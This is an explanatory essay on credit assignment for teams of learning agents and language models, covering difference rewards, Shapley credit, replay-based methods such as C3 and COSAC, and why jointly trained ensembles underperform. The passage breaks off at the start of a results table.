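David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced difference rewards to AI because they wanted to give many learning programs separate rewards without setting them against one another. In 1999, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they defined the "wonderful life utility" as roughly the change in the total if a component had never existed. The name comes from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* uses a broader definition, which allows any subtracted term that depends only on what the other components do.

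Write G(a, b) for the total when component i takes action a and the others take actions b, and let h(b) be the subtracted term. The component's reward is

D_i(a, b) = G(a, b) − h(b).

If the component switches from a to a′ while the others stay as they are, its reward changes by

D_i(a′, b) − D_i(a, b) = G(a′, b) − G(a, b),

because h(b) cancels. Any change that raises the component's reward therefore raises the total by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a system with this property "factored". Paying every component the whole total is the simplest example, with h equal to zero, as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) notes.

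The best joint behaviour is therefore always a Nash equilibrium although, as before, a strict pipeline can also get stuck with every stage idle.

The proof also requires that the component not affect h. A monitor can break this condition by accident, for example if it computes the "without the checker" score from drafts that the writer has already revised in response to the checker.

Subtracting the score without the component is meant to reduce noise. In the earlier team of ten, whose independent parts add up to the total, subtracting the other nine parts leaves each component with only its own part. In training, the subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the update, just as subtracting the expected reward V doesn't. But both scores have to reflect the same chance events. If the monitor gets the score without the component from a fresh, independent run, that run's noise adds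 to the first run's, and the difference reward is noisier than the total.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested how much this helps. The task was to choose a subset of flawed measuring devices whose errors nearly cancel. Each device had a simple learning program that decided whether to include it. With 100 devices, programs rewarded with the team's total had difficulty learning. The best results came from the "aristocrat utility", which rewards each program with the team's total minus the average total over the actions that program could have taken. A greedy random search performed between the two. The advantage of the aristocrat utility over the search grew with the number of devices, up to a factor of twenty with 1,000. However, each program had only two possible actions, so the average total was much easier to compute than an average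 over all the replies a language model might write.

Economists call the same construction a Groves payment. In 1973, Theodore Groves studied teams whose members hold private information and might misreport it. In his scheme, each member is paid an amount equal to everyone else's benefit, plus a term that the member can't influence. Adding the member's own benefit gives the total plus that term, so the member does best by helping the team. The earlier contract that left each owner with the whole output minus a fixed fee of $3 has the same form, with the fee as the term that the owner can't influence.

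Neither Groves payments nor difference rewards generally balance the budget. If a correct answer is worth $1, the question-answering system earns 80 cents per question on average, but paying the three owners their difference rewards would cost $1.30. With diminishing returns, the operator can afford the payments. The two retrievers that succeed 80% of the time together and 50% alone would each receive 30 cents, leaving the operator with 20 cents.

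Shapley values add up to the total, but they don't guarantee that a component's reward and the total move together, because they also count combinations of components that the operator never runs. Suppose the retriever could return shorter passages, which would raise accuracy from 60% to 70% without the checker but lower it from 80% to 76% with the checker. The retriever's difference reward would fall from 30 to 26 along with the total, but its Shapley value would rise from 13.3 to 13.7. A retriever trained on its Shapley value would therefore learn to return shorter passages, making the full system less accurate.

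### Training language models on their own contributions

Few researchers have tried any of this on teams of language models. Zhang's survey, which covers work through July 2026, includes 56 core methods, and only four are designed for multiple agents.

SHARP, a method from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that divides a question into subtasks and workers that carry them out with tools such as web search. All of them are the same network with different prompts. A worker's reward is

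0.9·R + 0.9·(R − R without the worker) + 0.1·(a score for valid tool calls),

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To find the score without a worker, the program masks that worker's output and leaves the rest of the attempt in place. If the team succeeds only because of a worker whose tool calls are all valid, that worker receives 1.9. If the team would have succeeded anyway, it receives 1.0.

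The paper presents this as an approximation to the Shapley value, but with one removal per worker it is a difference reward. The planner's bonus is instead proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits. This bonus is larger when the team can't succeed without its workers, so it doesn't necessarily favour a planner that makes the team more accurate.

The paper reports average gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. These are relative gains over the average of several earlier methods. The best of those methods, MATPO, gives every agent the same reward for the final answer. It averaged 30.81 on four sets of research questions, while SHARP averaged 32.56. The largest gain was on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, where MATPO scored 47.00 and SHARP scored 50.76. That test used only 200 questions, so each score has a standard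 error of up to about 3.5 points. On FRAMES, another of the four sets, the gain was only 0.19 points.

On MuSiQue, rewarding only the planner's contribution added 0.6 points and rewarding only the workers' added 1.0, but doing both added 3.76. The method's gain is therefore hard to divide simply between its parts, as is the question-answering system's score. Computing the credits roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

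After training, removing a worker turned a right answer into a wrong one in 12.96% of cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 4.40%. In the other cases, about 83%, removing the worker didn't change the score. Some of those workers may have been useless and others replaceable, but removing one worker at a time doesn't show which.

Difference rewards also inherit any errors in the total score. In one of SHARP's examples, the team had to say which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team answered accordingly. With the worker masked, the planner linked the governor, Thomas Jefferson, to the later Democratic-Republican tradition. The paper classes the worker as harmful, presumably because the answer key lists the Democratic-Republican Party.

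*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used actual Shapley values as part of a training reward. Copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, searched software documentation for contradictions that the researchers had planted. The team's answer combined every member's list of claims. The program could therefore calculate the score of any subset of members from their lists, without running the team again, but it needed a record of which member had made each claim.

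In one example, three members look for four planted contradictions. A true claim earns 0.25 and a false one loses 0.0625. The first member reports two true findings. The second reports one of the same findings and one false claim, and the third makes three false claims. The team's score is 0.25. The Shapley credits are 0.375, 0.0625 and −0.1875, because the first two members split the credit for the finding they share. If each member's credit is instead the team's score minus the score without that member, the credits are 0.25, −0.0625 and −0.1875, and nobody gets credit for the shared finding.

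He and colleagues trained in groups of four for 40 steps, then tested on new documents. In the results below, recall is the percentage of planted contradictions the team found, precision is the percentage of its claims that were right, and F1 combines the two.

| Training reward | Recall, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
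| Own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Team's score | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 | 20.1 |

Rewarding individual success more than doubled a member's F1 when it worked alone, but made its teams worse. Rewarding the team's score more than halved precision, partly because the training reward was F1, which can favor less precise claims. He and colleagues prove that one more claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, a threshold of only about 5% for an untrained team of four. The F1 of teams of four hardly changed, and the damage is clearer in teams of eight.

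He and colleagues attribute the loss of precision to members that aren't penalized for their own errors. That explanation fits the reward for individual success, but the team's reward already reflects the full effect of each member's claims, so noise from the other members' claims is a likelier cause in that case. Shapley credit did best on every measure, although in teams of eight its F1 was only 0.6 points above the untrained model's. The experiment covers one small model and one task in which contributions are unusually easy to separate.

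Yang and colleagues proposed in November 2025 to treat successful and failed runs differently, but they have not tested the idea and leave experiments to future work. After a success, their method calculates each agent's Shapley value by replaying the run with some agents replaced by a default. A judge then labels each of the agent's k messages +1, 0 or −1, according to whether the message fits the direction of the agent's overall contribution. Message t receives

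φ_i·[1/k + λ·(s_t − s̄)],

where s_t is its label, s̄ is the agent's average label and λ sets how much the labels matter. If an agent has a credit of 0.3 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1, then with λ = 0.25 the messages receive 0.175, 0.1 and 0.025, which still add up to 0.3.

Shapley credits can be informative after a failure, although Yang and colleagues consider them of little use. The total is zero, so the credits have to add up to zero, but individual credits can still be positive or negative. If the writer alone would have been right and the checker spoiled the answer, the Shapley values are +0.5 for the writer, −0.5 for the checker and 0 for a retriever that made no difference. The credits are uninformative only when no subset of the agents would have succeeded, because then they are all zero.

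When a run fails, Yang and colleagues would instead look for the first message that sent it off course and train the model to prefer a better alternative. They would find that message with a binary search. A judge decides whether the run was still on track at the midpoint, and the search continues in the half where the error must lie, so a run of 100 messages takes about seven checks. But this search is reliable only if a run that goes wrong stays wrong, and Yang and colleagues also want to reward agents that repair earlier mistakes. If a run goes wrong, recovers and goes wrong again, the search may find the second error and miss the first.

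## Can credit be traced by replaying a run?

An operator can use a difference reward to measure what the system would lose without a component. Training requires comparing a component's message with others it could have written, because an update changes which message the component writes, not whether it takes part. Suppose the system answers a certain question correctly 50% of the time without any passages and 80% of the time with the passages the retriever usually finds. In one run, the retriever makes a poor search, and with those passages the system is right only 60% of the time. The difference reward for that search is +10 points, but the retriever should learn to make it less often because the result is 20 points worse than usual.

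The advantage of a single message gives the right sign. Let u be a decision point, a moment when one component reads some text h_u and writes a message a_u. The credit for the message is

A(u) = E[R | h_u, a_u] − E[R | h_u],

where R is the total score. This is the average score after that message, minus the average over all the messages the component might have written in its place. The poor search gets 60 − 80 = −20 points. But a run contains only one message at each decision point and ends in one score, so the monitor has to predict how the other messages would have turned out, or go back and try them.

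### Predicting credit from the team's reward

Researchers who trained teams of game-playing agents mostly predicted it. In 2017, the work in which Sunehag and colleagues described lazy agents also proposed value-decomposition networks, or VDN. Each agent has its own network, which estimates the value of an action a_i given what that agent has seen, h_i. The sum of these estimates has to predict the team's return:

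Q_total = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n).

Training needs only the team's reward, because the program adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error of the sum. Each agent can then pick the action its own network rates highest, and together these choices maximize the sum.

A sum can't represent how the value of one agent's action depends on what another agent does. Suppose a writer and a checker each choose metric or imperial units, and the team scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting sum predicts 0.5 for each, so neither agent learns to prefer either unit.

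QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

Q_total = f(Q_1, …, Q_n; s), with ∂Q_total/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Here s is the state of the whole game, which the program uses only during training. Because a higher individual value can never lower the total, each agent can choose its own best action separately. QMIX can represent a task that succeeds only if both agents do their part, while a sum of individual values can only approximate it. QMIX still fails on the matching units example, because switching to metric helps with one partner and hurts with the other.

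COMA, published by Foerster and colleagues in the same year, estimates an advantage directly. It trains a critic, a network that predicts the team's return from the state and everyone's actions, and gives agent i the credit

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a_i′ | h_i) · Q(s, (a_i′, a_−i)).

The sum runs over every action a_i′ that the agent could have taken, weighted by its probability, while the other agents' actions a_−i stay fixed. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility, with the critic's predictions in place of actual scores. Suppose the checker reads the passages closely in half of its runs and skims them in the other half. If the critic correctly predicts 85% after close reading and 75% after skimming, the baseline is 80% and the credits are +5 and −5 points. These credits don't depend on the luck of a particular run, but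 they do depend on the critic's accuracy.

These methods don't fit language models well. COMA's sum covers every possible action, and nobody can list every message a model might write. Its critic also has to cover combinations of actions, and four agents with ten actions each have 10,000 combinations. VDN, QMIX and COMA were designed for agents that act at the same moment, whereas a writer reads the retriever's passages before drafting. Much of a message's value therefore depends on how later components respond to it.

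Some later methods kept a simpler critic. MAPPO trains one network to predict the team's average score from each decision point, based on what all the agents have seen, without comparing actions. Others use a language model to assign credit. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes LLM-MCA, which gives the record of an episode to a trained language model with fixed weights. The model returns a number for each agent at each step.

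MAGRPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the critic and doesn't divide credit among the components. It treats a complete reply as one action and gives every component the same advantage, the attempt's score minus the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. Each component's advantage therefore still includes noise from the other components.

Conversations create another problem for group comparisons. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that attempts at the same task soon diverge, so ordinary GRPO compares messages written in reply to different prompts. If the retriever finds good passages in one attempt and bad ones in another, the writer's drafts are not comparable. A fair comparison needs several drafts based on the same passages.

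### Running the alternatives

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) obtain such a comparison by restarting recorded runs, a method called C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation). Zhang's May 2026 survey of agent teams found no other method among its 84 entries that explicitly estimated what a single message contributed compared with alternatives. Researchers had already used similar restarts to train single models on mathematics.

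C3 first runs the team with its current weights and records the trace. At a chosen decision point, it gives the component the same text again and samples n alternative messages. It then resets the system to that point, inserts one alternative, and lets the later components finish the run. It does this c_j times for alternative j and averages the scores:

Q̂_j = (R_1 + … + R_{c_j}) / c_j.

Finally, it subtracts the average score of the other alternatives, weighted by how many times it ran each one:

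Â_j = Q̂_j − Σ_{k≠j} c_k·Q̂_k / Σ_{k≠j} c_k.

Suppose C3 samples four searches for the retriever and has the writer and the checker finish each one five times. The answers are right five, four, four and three times, so the averages are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. C3 credits each search with its average minus a baseline, which is the average of the other three searches. The baseline is 0.73 for the best search and 0.87 for the worst, so the credits are +0.27, 0, 0 and −0.27, and a training program can use them as advantages. If the baseline were the average of all four searches, the best and worst credits would shrink to +0.2 and −0.2. Leaving out the search being evaluated removes this shrinkage on average, but the baseline still varies with the alternatives that C3 happens to sample.

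A replay keeps only the text before the decision point fixed. If a different search leads the writer to a different draft, that change counts as part of the search's effect. Credit therefore depends on the other components too. An excellent plan that the current writer can't follow gets a low score, but may get a high one after the writer improves. Zhang's survey of credit assignment treats credit as undefined until someone specifies the alternatives, how the run continues, and the scorer.

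### When the record is complete enough

Restarting from a trace gives an unbiased estimate only if nothing outside the trace affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues state the condition as

P(later messages, R | a_u = a, trace so far) = P(later messages, R | a_u = a, full state),

where a is a message that the program inserts, and the full state includes everything that could influence the rest of the run. The alternatives also have to be independent draws from the same model, and the number of continuations can't depend on how the earlier ones turned out.

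They distinguish three cases:

- Recorded: the trace contains every relevant variable, and the program restores all of them. For the retriever, this means the results and side effects of each search, the version of the search tool, any stored memory, and the decision about which component acts next.
- Resampled: a component behaves randomly, and the program draws its behaviour afresh from the same distribution. The estimate stays unbiased but becomes noisier.
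- Hidden state: something that matters, such as a file that an agent has deleted, is neither in the trace nor redrawn correctly. The method then offers no guarantee.

A system counts as the third case until someone shows that it belongs in one of the others. The mathematics teams in the experiments met the condition by construction, because each component read only the problem, earlier messages and a fixed template.

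Hidden state can do more harm than noise. Zhang proves that, without restoration of that state or further assumptions, text records may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the retriever has two search tools, and an unrecorded server condition decides which one it uses. Each condition occurs half the time, and every run succeeds. The first tool might always work, while the second works only under the condition in which the retriever uses it. The first would then be better by 50 percentage points. But the reverse could also be true, which would make the second better by the same amount. The records are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

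Feeding recorded text back into a model may also give slightly different probabilities than continuing the original computation would, depending on how the server batches requests. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that these differences average out to nearly zero. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they vary.

### What deleting an agent measures

It would take less compute to delete a component's message, run the rest of the team, and subtract the resulting score from the actual one. CCPO, another method from 2026, does this for a pair of agents. In the example, the system is right 50% of the time without passages, so the four searches would get credits of +0.5, +0.3, +0.3 and +0.1. If the retriever's searches average 80%, their true advantages are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Deletion ranks the searches correctly but makes every credit 0.3 too high.

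That offset is the value of having the retriever at all. More runs make the 50% estimate more precise, but the offset remains because the correct baseline is 80%. Chen and colleagues prove that the offset can't exceed the product of two numbers. The first is the statistical distance between what a later component reads with and without the message, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is how much the expected score varies with what that component reads. If no later component reads the message, the offset is zero. If one reads it word for word, the distance is close to 1, because a language model almost never writes an empty message on its own.

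Despite its bias, deletion still trains the component in the right direction on average. The offset is the same for every message at a decision point, so it cancels out over many updates, like the subtracted term in a difference reward. In a small sample, however, even the poor search receives a positive credit, which makes training more erratic. The offset also differs between decision points, so comparing components by their credits can be misleading.

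Chen and colleagues measured the offset by deleting the first agent's plan on 150 mathematics problems in a three-agent team. They looked most closely at 52 problems on which the plan strongly influenced the final answer and alternative plans had different success rates. On these problems, the offset averaged only +0.02, and its mean absolute value was 0.20. Much of the 0.20 could be sampling noise, because each estimate used 16 runs with a plan. The average of those runs can have a standard error of 0.125, and the runs without a plan add more error. The experiment doesn't show that deletion gives badly wrong results on these problems, and the average offset suggests that the later agents did almost as well without the plan.

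### How a fixed budget thins out

The noise in C3's credits follows a simple formula. If the score has variance σ² once the message is fixed, and each of n alternatives gets c continuations, then

Var(Â_j) = σ²·n / (c·(n − 1)).

This is the noise from the continuations alone, with the set of alternatives held fixed. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, the standard deviation is 0.29 when success and failure are equally likely, which is larger than most of the credits in the example. In teams with 2 to 10 decision points, the measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted variance.

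The number of components doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters when compute is fixed. Suppose a developer can run eight alternatives per problem, each with one continuation. Two decision points get four alternatives each, and four get two each, the fewest that allow any comparison. With five or more, an even split leaves some messages with nothing to compare them with. Keeping four alternatives at every point of a ten-agent chain takes 40 alternatives per problem.

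Chen and colleagues also tested six teams with the same generous budget of four alternatives at the first decision point and four continuations of each. All the teams used the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. In the table, the signal is the variance of the alternatives' true success rates, and the noise is the variance of an average over four continuations. Reliability is the rank correlation between the alternatives' order based on two of the continuations and their order based on the other two. It is 1 if the two orders always agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

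| Team | Decision points | Signal | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

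The reliability is close to S/(S + 2N) in every row, where S is the signal and N is the noise. Reliability drops mainly because the first message makes less difference to the final answer. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so one restatement is about as good as another. C3 would need roughly 50 times as many continuations to rank that agent's messages as reliably as those of the two-agent team. A developer might do better to use the runs on a decision that matters more.

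### Is replay better than a trained critic?

A critic needs no extra runs once it is trained, so replay is worth its extra runs only if it is more accurate. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a pair of agents, one that writes a plan and one that solves the problem. They collected four alternative plans at each of 500 decision points, with four continuations per plan. They trained a critic on 400 of these points and kept 100 for testing. They ran each plan at the test points another 16 times to get a reference.

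C3's ranking of the plans had an average correlation of 0.69 with the reference, and the critic's had 0.29. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with the reference, so C3 came close to the limit set by noise in the reference. These averages leave out points where one of the methods rated all four plans equally.

The critic was a small text encoder trained on 1,600 rated plans. Using up to four times as much training data didn't close the gap, but a larger model might make a better critic. The test also used the team in which replay is most reliable.

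Training with C3 produced a pair of agents that scored higher on MATH500 than pairs trained with MAPPO or MAGRPO. All three methods started from the same model and were allowed eight finished attempts per problem. With messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 scored 82.8%, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%. C3's gain of 8.28 points over MAGRPO was consistent across five training runs, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 9.1. On three other mathematics tests, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO were not statistically significant.

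C3's advantage almost disappeared when messages could be four times as long. C3 then scored 89.5% on MATH500 and MAPPO scored 88.9%. MAGRPO reached 89.0%, but its training then collapsed and its score fell to 1.9%. The untrained pair scored 88.5%, more than any trained pair scored under the short limit. This suggests that much of C3's large gain came from learning to finish within 512 tokens, although the two experiments also differed in training data and how the models generated answers.

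In the longer experiment, C3 used 120 million training tokens, 37% fewer than MAPPO's 191.9 million. C3 runs every alternative, but it saved tokens by reusing messages. For each problem, MAPPO wrote eight plans and eight solutions, 16 messages in all, while C3 wrote two plans and four solutions to each, ten in all. C3 used the four solutions to judge their plan and also compared them with one another to credit the solver. The drawback is that C3 compared only two plans per problem.

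### Modelling the score instead

C3 has to score every continuation. This takes little work when a program checks a mathematical answer, but much more when a person or a large model judges the output. COSAC, which Deshmukh and colleagues presented in April 2026, avoids the extra scoring. It estimates the same quantity as C3, the average total score after a message minus the average before it.

COSAC first fits a sum to the scores of an ordinary batch of runs,

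f̂(a) = φ_1(a_1) + … + φ_K(a_K),

where φ_k(a_k) is the estimated contribution of component k's action. This is VDN's idea applied to the score of a finished run. COSAC then asks the later components to write new continuations, but uses f̂ to estimate their scores. Each credit has a direct part, from the component's own term, and an indirect part, from its effect on later components.

For example, suppose two agents answer a multiple-choice question in turn. The fitted model adds 0.2 if the first agent chooses B and 0.4 if the second does. The first agent chooses B half the time. The second chooses B 90% of the time when the first does and 50% of the time when it doesn't, or 70% overall. Choosing B then gives the first agent a direct credit of 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1 and an indirect credit of 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.08.

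The sum needs a limited set of actions that recur across runs, so COSAC sorts free text into groups. On multiple-choice questions, it groups replies by the chosen option. Two replies with the same option get the same direct credit, even if only one contains sound reasoning.

Deshmukh and colleagues trained four copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten science questions, chosen because the agents initially disagreed on them and had room to improve. When the reward was for agreeing on the correct answer, COSAC's team reward averaged 0.721 over the whole of training (the area under its learning curve), compared with 0.663 for MAGRPO. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the agents were scored on the ten training questions, not on new ones. When the reward was for individual correctness, COSAC still learned slightly faster on average, but MAGRPO ended with the higher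 reward, 0.922 against 0.903, a difference that is also within the margin of error.

COSAC also reached a higher average reward than MAGRPO in a coding team of four agents (0.948 vs. 0.867). One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the difference, and in 22 of the 30 paired runs both methods ended with the same reward.

Simpler simulated games, repeated many more times, show more clearly when dividing the credit helps. With two agents, MAGRPO learned slightly better than COSAC. With four they were about equal, and with ten COSAC's average shortfall from the best possible reward was 18% smaller. In another game, two agents were rewarded when their numbers were both odd or both even, much like the agents that had to match units. COSAC's plain sum did worse than MAGRPO, with a shortfall of 0.144 against 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of actions lowered COSAC's shortfall to 0.084, but the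 number of terms grows quickly as the team gets larger.

C3 learned more slowly than MAGRPO in these simulations and on the science questions, the opposite of the result in C3's own paper. In the simulations, every method had the same limit on scores, and C3 used many of them on continuations, which left fewer for further updates. In the mathematics experiment, the solver's answers served two purposes, so C3 needed no more scores than the other methods. How C3 compares with a shared reward therefore depends on which resource is limited and how much of each continuation the training program can reuse.

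### What the monitor has to see

MAGRPO, C3 and COSAC need each component's recorded messages in addition to the total score, but they don't need a separate score for the retriever, the writer or the checker. MAGRPO uses the messages only to update the component that wrote them. COSAC also sorts them into groups and has later components respond to them. C3 requires full replay, including a new total score for each continuation.

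M-GRPO also has a model judge some of the work. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, designed it for a main agent that plans and a sub-agent, a different language model, that searches the web when called. The main agent might call the sub-agent twice in one attempt and seven times in another, so it is awkward to train both in equal batches. M-GRPO fixes the number of calls per attempt at eight by copying randomly chosen calls when there are too few and dropping some when there are too many. As a result, the only call in one attempt gets eight times the weight of a call in an attempt with eight. M-GRPO then computes advantages separately for each agent.

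The sub-agent's reward for a properly formatted reply is

β_1·(valid format) + β_2·(main agent's answer is correct) + β_3·(a language model's rating of the subtask).

The correctness term is the same for every call in an attempt, so a useless search shares the credit for a right answer. Only the rating, which scores the component's own work, can distinguish it from a useful search in the same format. Hong and colleagues report that M-GRPO did better on three sets of research tasks than training a single agent or training the main agent while leaving the sub-agent unchanged. These comparisons show that training both agents helps, but they don't isolate the effect of M-GRPO's way of assigning credit.

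The two agents trained on separate servers, which exchanged rewards and a few other statistics through a shared database but shared no weight updates. Two firms could in principle train their components this way if the main agent's owner disclosed the final score and each firm kept a record of the messages its own model read and wrote. Replay would require more cooperation, because the later components have to run again for every alternative.

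## What happens when an ensemble is trained on its combined prediction?

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, a formula gives each prediction's effect on the average. If five models forecast tomorrow's temperature and an app reports the average, raising one forecast by a degree raises the average by a fifth of a degree. The training program can therefore calculate exactly how each model's weights affect the combined error. It doesn't need to replay runs, as developers do when they have no formula for how a different search would have changed the writer's answer.

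This makes it easy to set up joint training, in which the program adjusts all the members to reduce the error of their combined prediction. In independent training, the program adjusts each member to reduce that member's own error, then averages the predictions. Although joint training directly reduces the error the operator cares about, it often produces a worse ensemble than independent training, and researchers disagree about why.

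### Combined error and diversity

Let f_j be member j's prediction, f̄ the average of all M predictions, and y the correct value, or target. Each member's error has two parts:

f_j − y = (f_j − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products cancel in the average over all members, because the distances f_j − f̄ add up to zero. That leaves

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M)·Σ(f_j − y)² − (1/M)·Σ(f_j − f̄)².

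The combined squared error is the average individual squared error minus the diversity, which is the average squared distance between the members' predictions and their mean. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity in 1994. Suppose the true temperature is 0 degrees and two models forecast 3 and −1. Their average is 1, so the combined error is 1. The individual errors are 9 and 1, which average 5, and the diversity is 4.

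A similar identity holds for classification, as Veselý and Jitaru (2026) show in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* Here the error is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, and the diversity is a KL divergence. The identity is exact if the ensemble takes a geometric mean of its members' probabilities, which amounts to averaging their logits, the raw scores that the models turn into probabilities.

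Diversity is never negative, so the combined error never exceeds the average individual error. But more diversity lowers the combined error only if the average individual error doesn't rise by as much. Suppose the target is 0 and two models both predict 0, so the combined error, the individual errors and the diversity are all 0. If the predictions move to +1 and −1, the average individual error and the diversity both rise to 1, but the combined error stays at 0 because the predictions still average to 0.

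Joint training can produce predictions of +1 and −1 without anything pushing them apart. The derivative of the combined error with respect to any one prediction is 2(f̄ − y)/M, which is the same for every member. If the target is 0 and the models start at 0 and 2, their average is too high, so training lowers both. If both predictions respond equally, they stop at −1 and +1. The first model started with the correct prediction and ends with an error that cancels the second's. Independent training would have kept the first prediction at 0 and lowered the second to 0.

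### Learner collusion

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) named this pattern "learner collusion" in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. They argue that jointly trained members shift their predictions in opposite directions, which inflates diversity without improving the combined prediction.

"Collusion" here describes only the pattern. The training program adjusts each network's weights, and the combined error is the only link between the networks. They exchange no messages, have no access to one another's predictions and have no intentions. This differs from collusion among components that have incentives of their own.

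Jeffares and colleagues compared the two methods by training ensembles on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used eight network designs, with three to ten members per ensemble, and judged every ensemble by its combined prediction. Independent training did better with all eight designs, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.10% of the test images correctly after independent training and 62.74% after joint training. For five SqueezeNets, which are much smaller, the figures were 56.25% and 42.69%.

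They looked for collusion itself in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks, trained to predict numbers in four tables of data. They varied the training loss between the two extremes:

mixed loss = (1 − w)·(combined error) + w·(average individual error).

Joint training corresponds to w = 0 and independent training to w = 1. If two models predict +c and −c for a target of 0, the mixed loss is w·c². Any positive w therefore penalizes the offsets, while joint training does not. A negative w would reward them, and the mixed loss would fall without limit as c grew. Jeffares and colleagues prove that this happens with a negative w for any loss function that has no upper limit.

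In the experiments, diversity stayed fairly low for most values of w and rose sharply as w approached zero, where it was often much larger than the combined error. To see how much of it came from constant offsets, the researchers subtracted from each member's predictions their average difference from the ensemble's. This typically removed about half the diversity of the jointly trained ensembles. Dropping 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random badly harmed jointly trained ensembles but had little effect on most others. The two-model example shows why. With predictions of +1 and −1, dropping either model raises the combined error from 0 to 1.

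These tests show that offsets develop, but constant offsets can't explain why joint training does worse on new data. They cancel on new examples as well as training examples, so removing them doesn't change any combined prediction. The harm would have to come from offsets that vary with the input and cancel only on the training examples, or from members that each add little of their own. Jeffares and colleagues emphasize that a jointly trained ensemble may in effect be making one prediction rather than several. It would then lose the benefit of averaging models that make different mistakes.

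The results on one of the four tables, which contains Facebook data, fit this interpretation. Diversity rose sharply there too, but the error on new data hardly changed. The researchers think almost all the useful information was in a single column, so even real diversity would not have helped.

To test whether the diversity carried over to new data, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small labelled images, and tracked the gap between the combined loss on the test images and on the training images. The gap grew larger under joint training, which suggests that the diversity did not carry over. However, joint training also reduced the loss on the training images more slowly. In an appendix, they suggest that the combined loss may be harder to minimize, so independent training finds a better solution even though its objective is slightly worse.

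### Members that get too little of the training signal

Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, make that difficulty the main explanation. They study ensembles that average probabilities. If member j gives the right answer a probability of p_j, the combined loss on that question is

−log[(p_1 + … + p_m)/m].

The gradient of this loss with respect to member j's weights is the gradient of its own log loss, multiplied by

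r_j = p_j / (p_1 + … + p_m).

Lin and colleagues call r_j, the member's share of the training signal, its responsibility for the question. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 to the right answer. Their responsibilities are 0.9/0.91 = 0.989 and 0.01/0.91 = 0.011. The second member needs far more correction but gets only about 1% of the signal.

Under independent training, each of the two would get a share of 0.5. The mixed loss gives member j a share of

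(1 − w)·r_j + w/m.

With w = 0.1, the second member's share is 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.05, or about 0.06, more than five times as large as before. A member's share can't fall below w/m, however badly it does.

Without this minimum, an ensemble can get stuck making predictions no better than chance. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One always puts 99.9% on yes and the other 99.9% on no, so their average is always 50%. When the right answer is yes, the first model has almost nothing left to learn and the second has a responsibility of only 0.001. When the right answer is no, the roles are reversed, so neither model is corrected much on any question. Lin and colleagues prove that the correction shrinks towards zero as such members become more certain, whereas any positive w keeps the correction above a fixed level for a member that is confidently wrong.

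Small updates don't necessarily slow learning. Optimizers such as AdamW, the optimizer used for the language models, rescale each weight's updates, so a member with a small share of every question can still take steps of normal size. The rescaling doesn't change the balance between questions, though, so the member still learns mostly from those on which it already does well compared with the other members.

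### Results with language models

Lin and colleagues tested this on four language models. For each model, they trained an ensemble of eight adapters on 170,300 multiple-choice questions from eight reasoning benchmarks. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The table gives the percentage of new questions answered correctly, averaged over the benchmarks.

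| Language model | Before training | Joint | Mixed, w = 0.1 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
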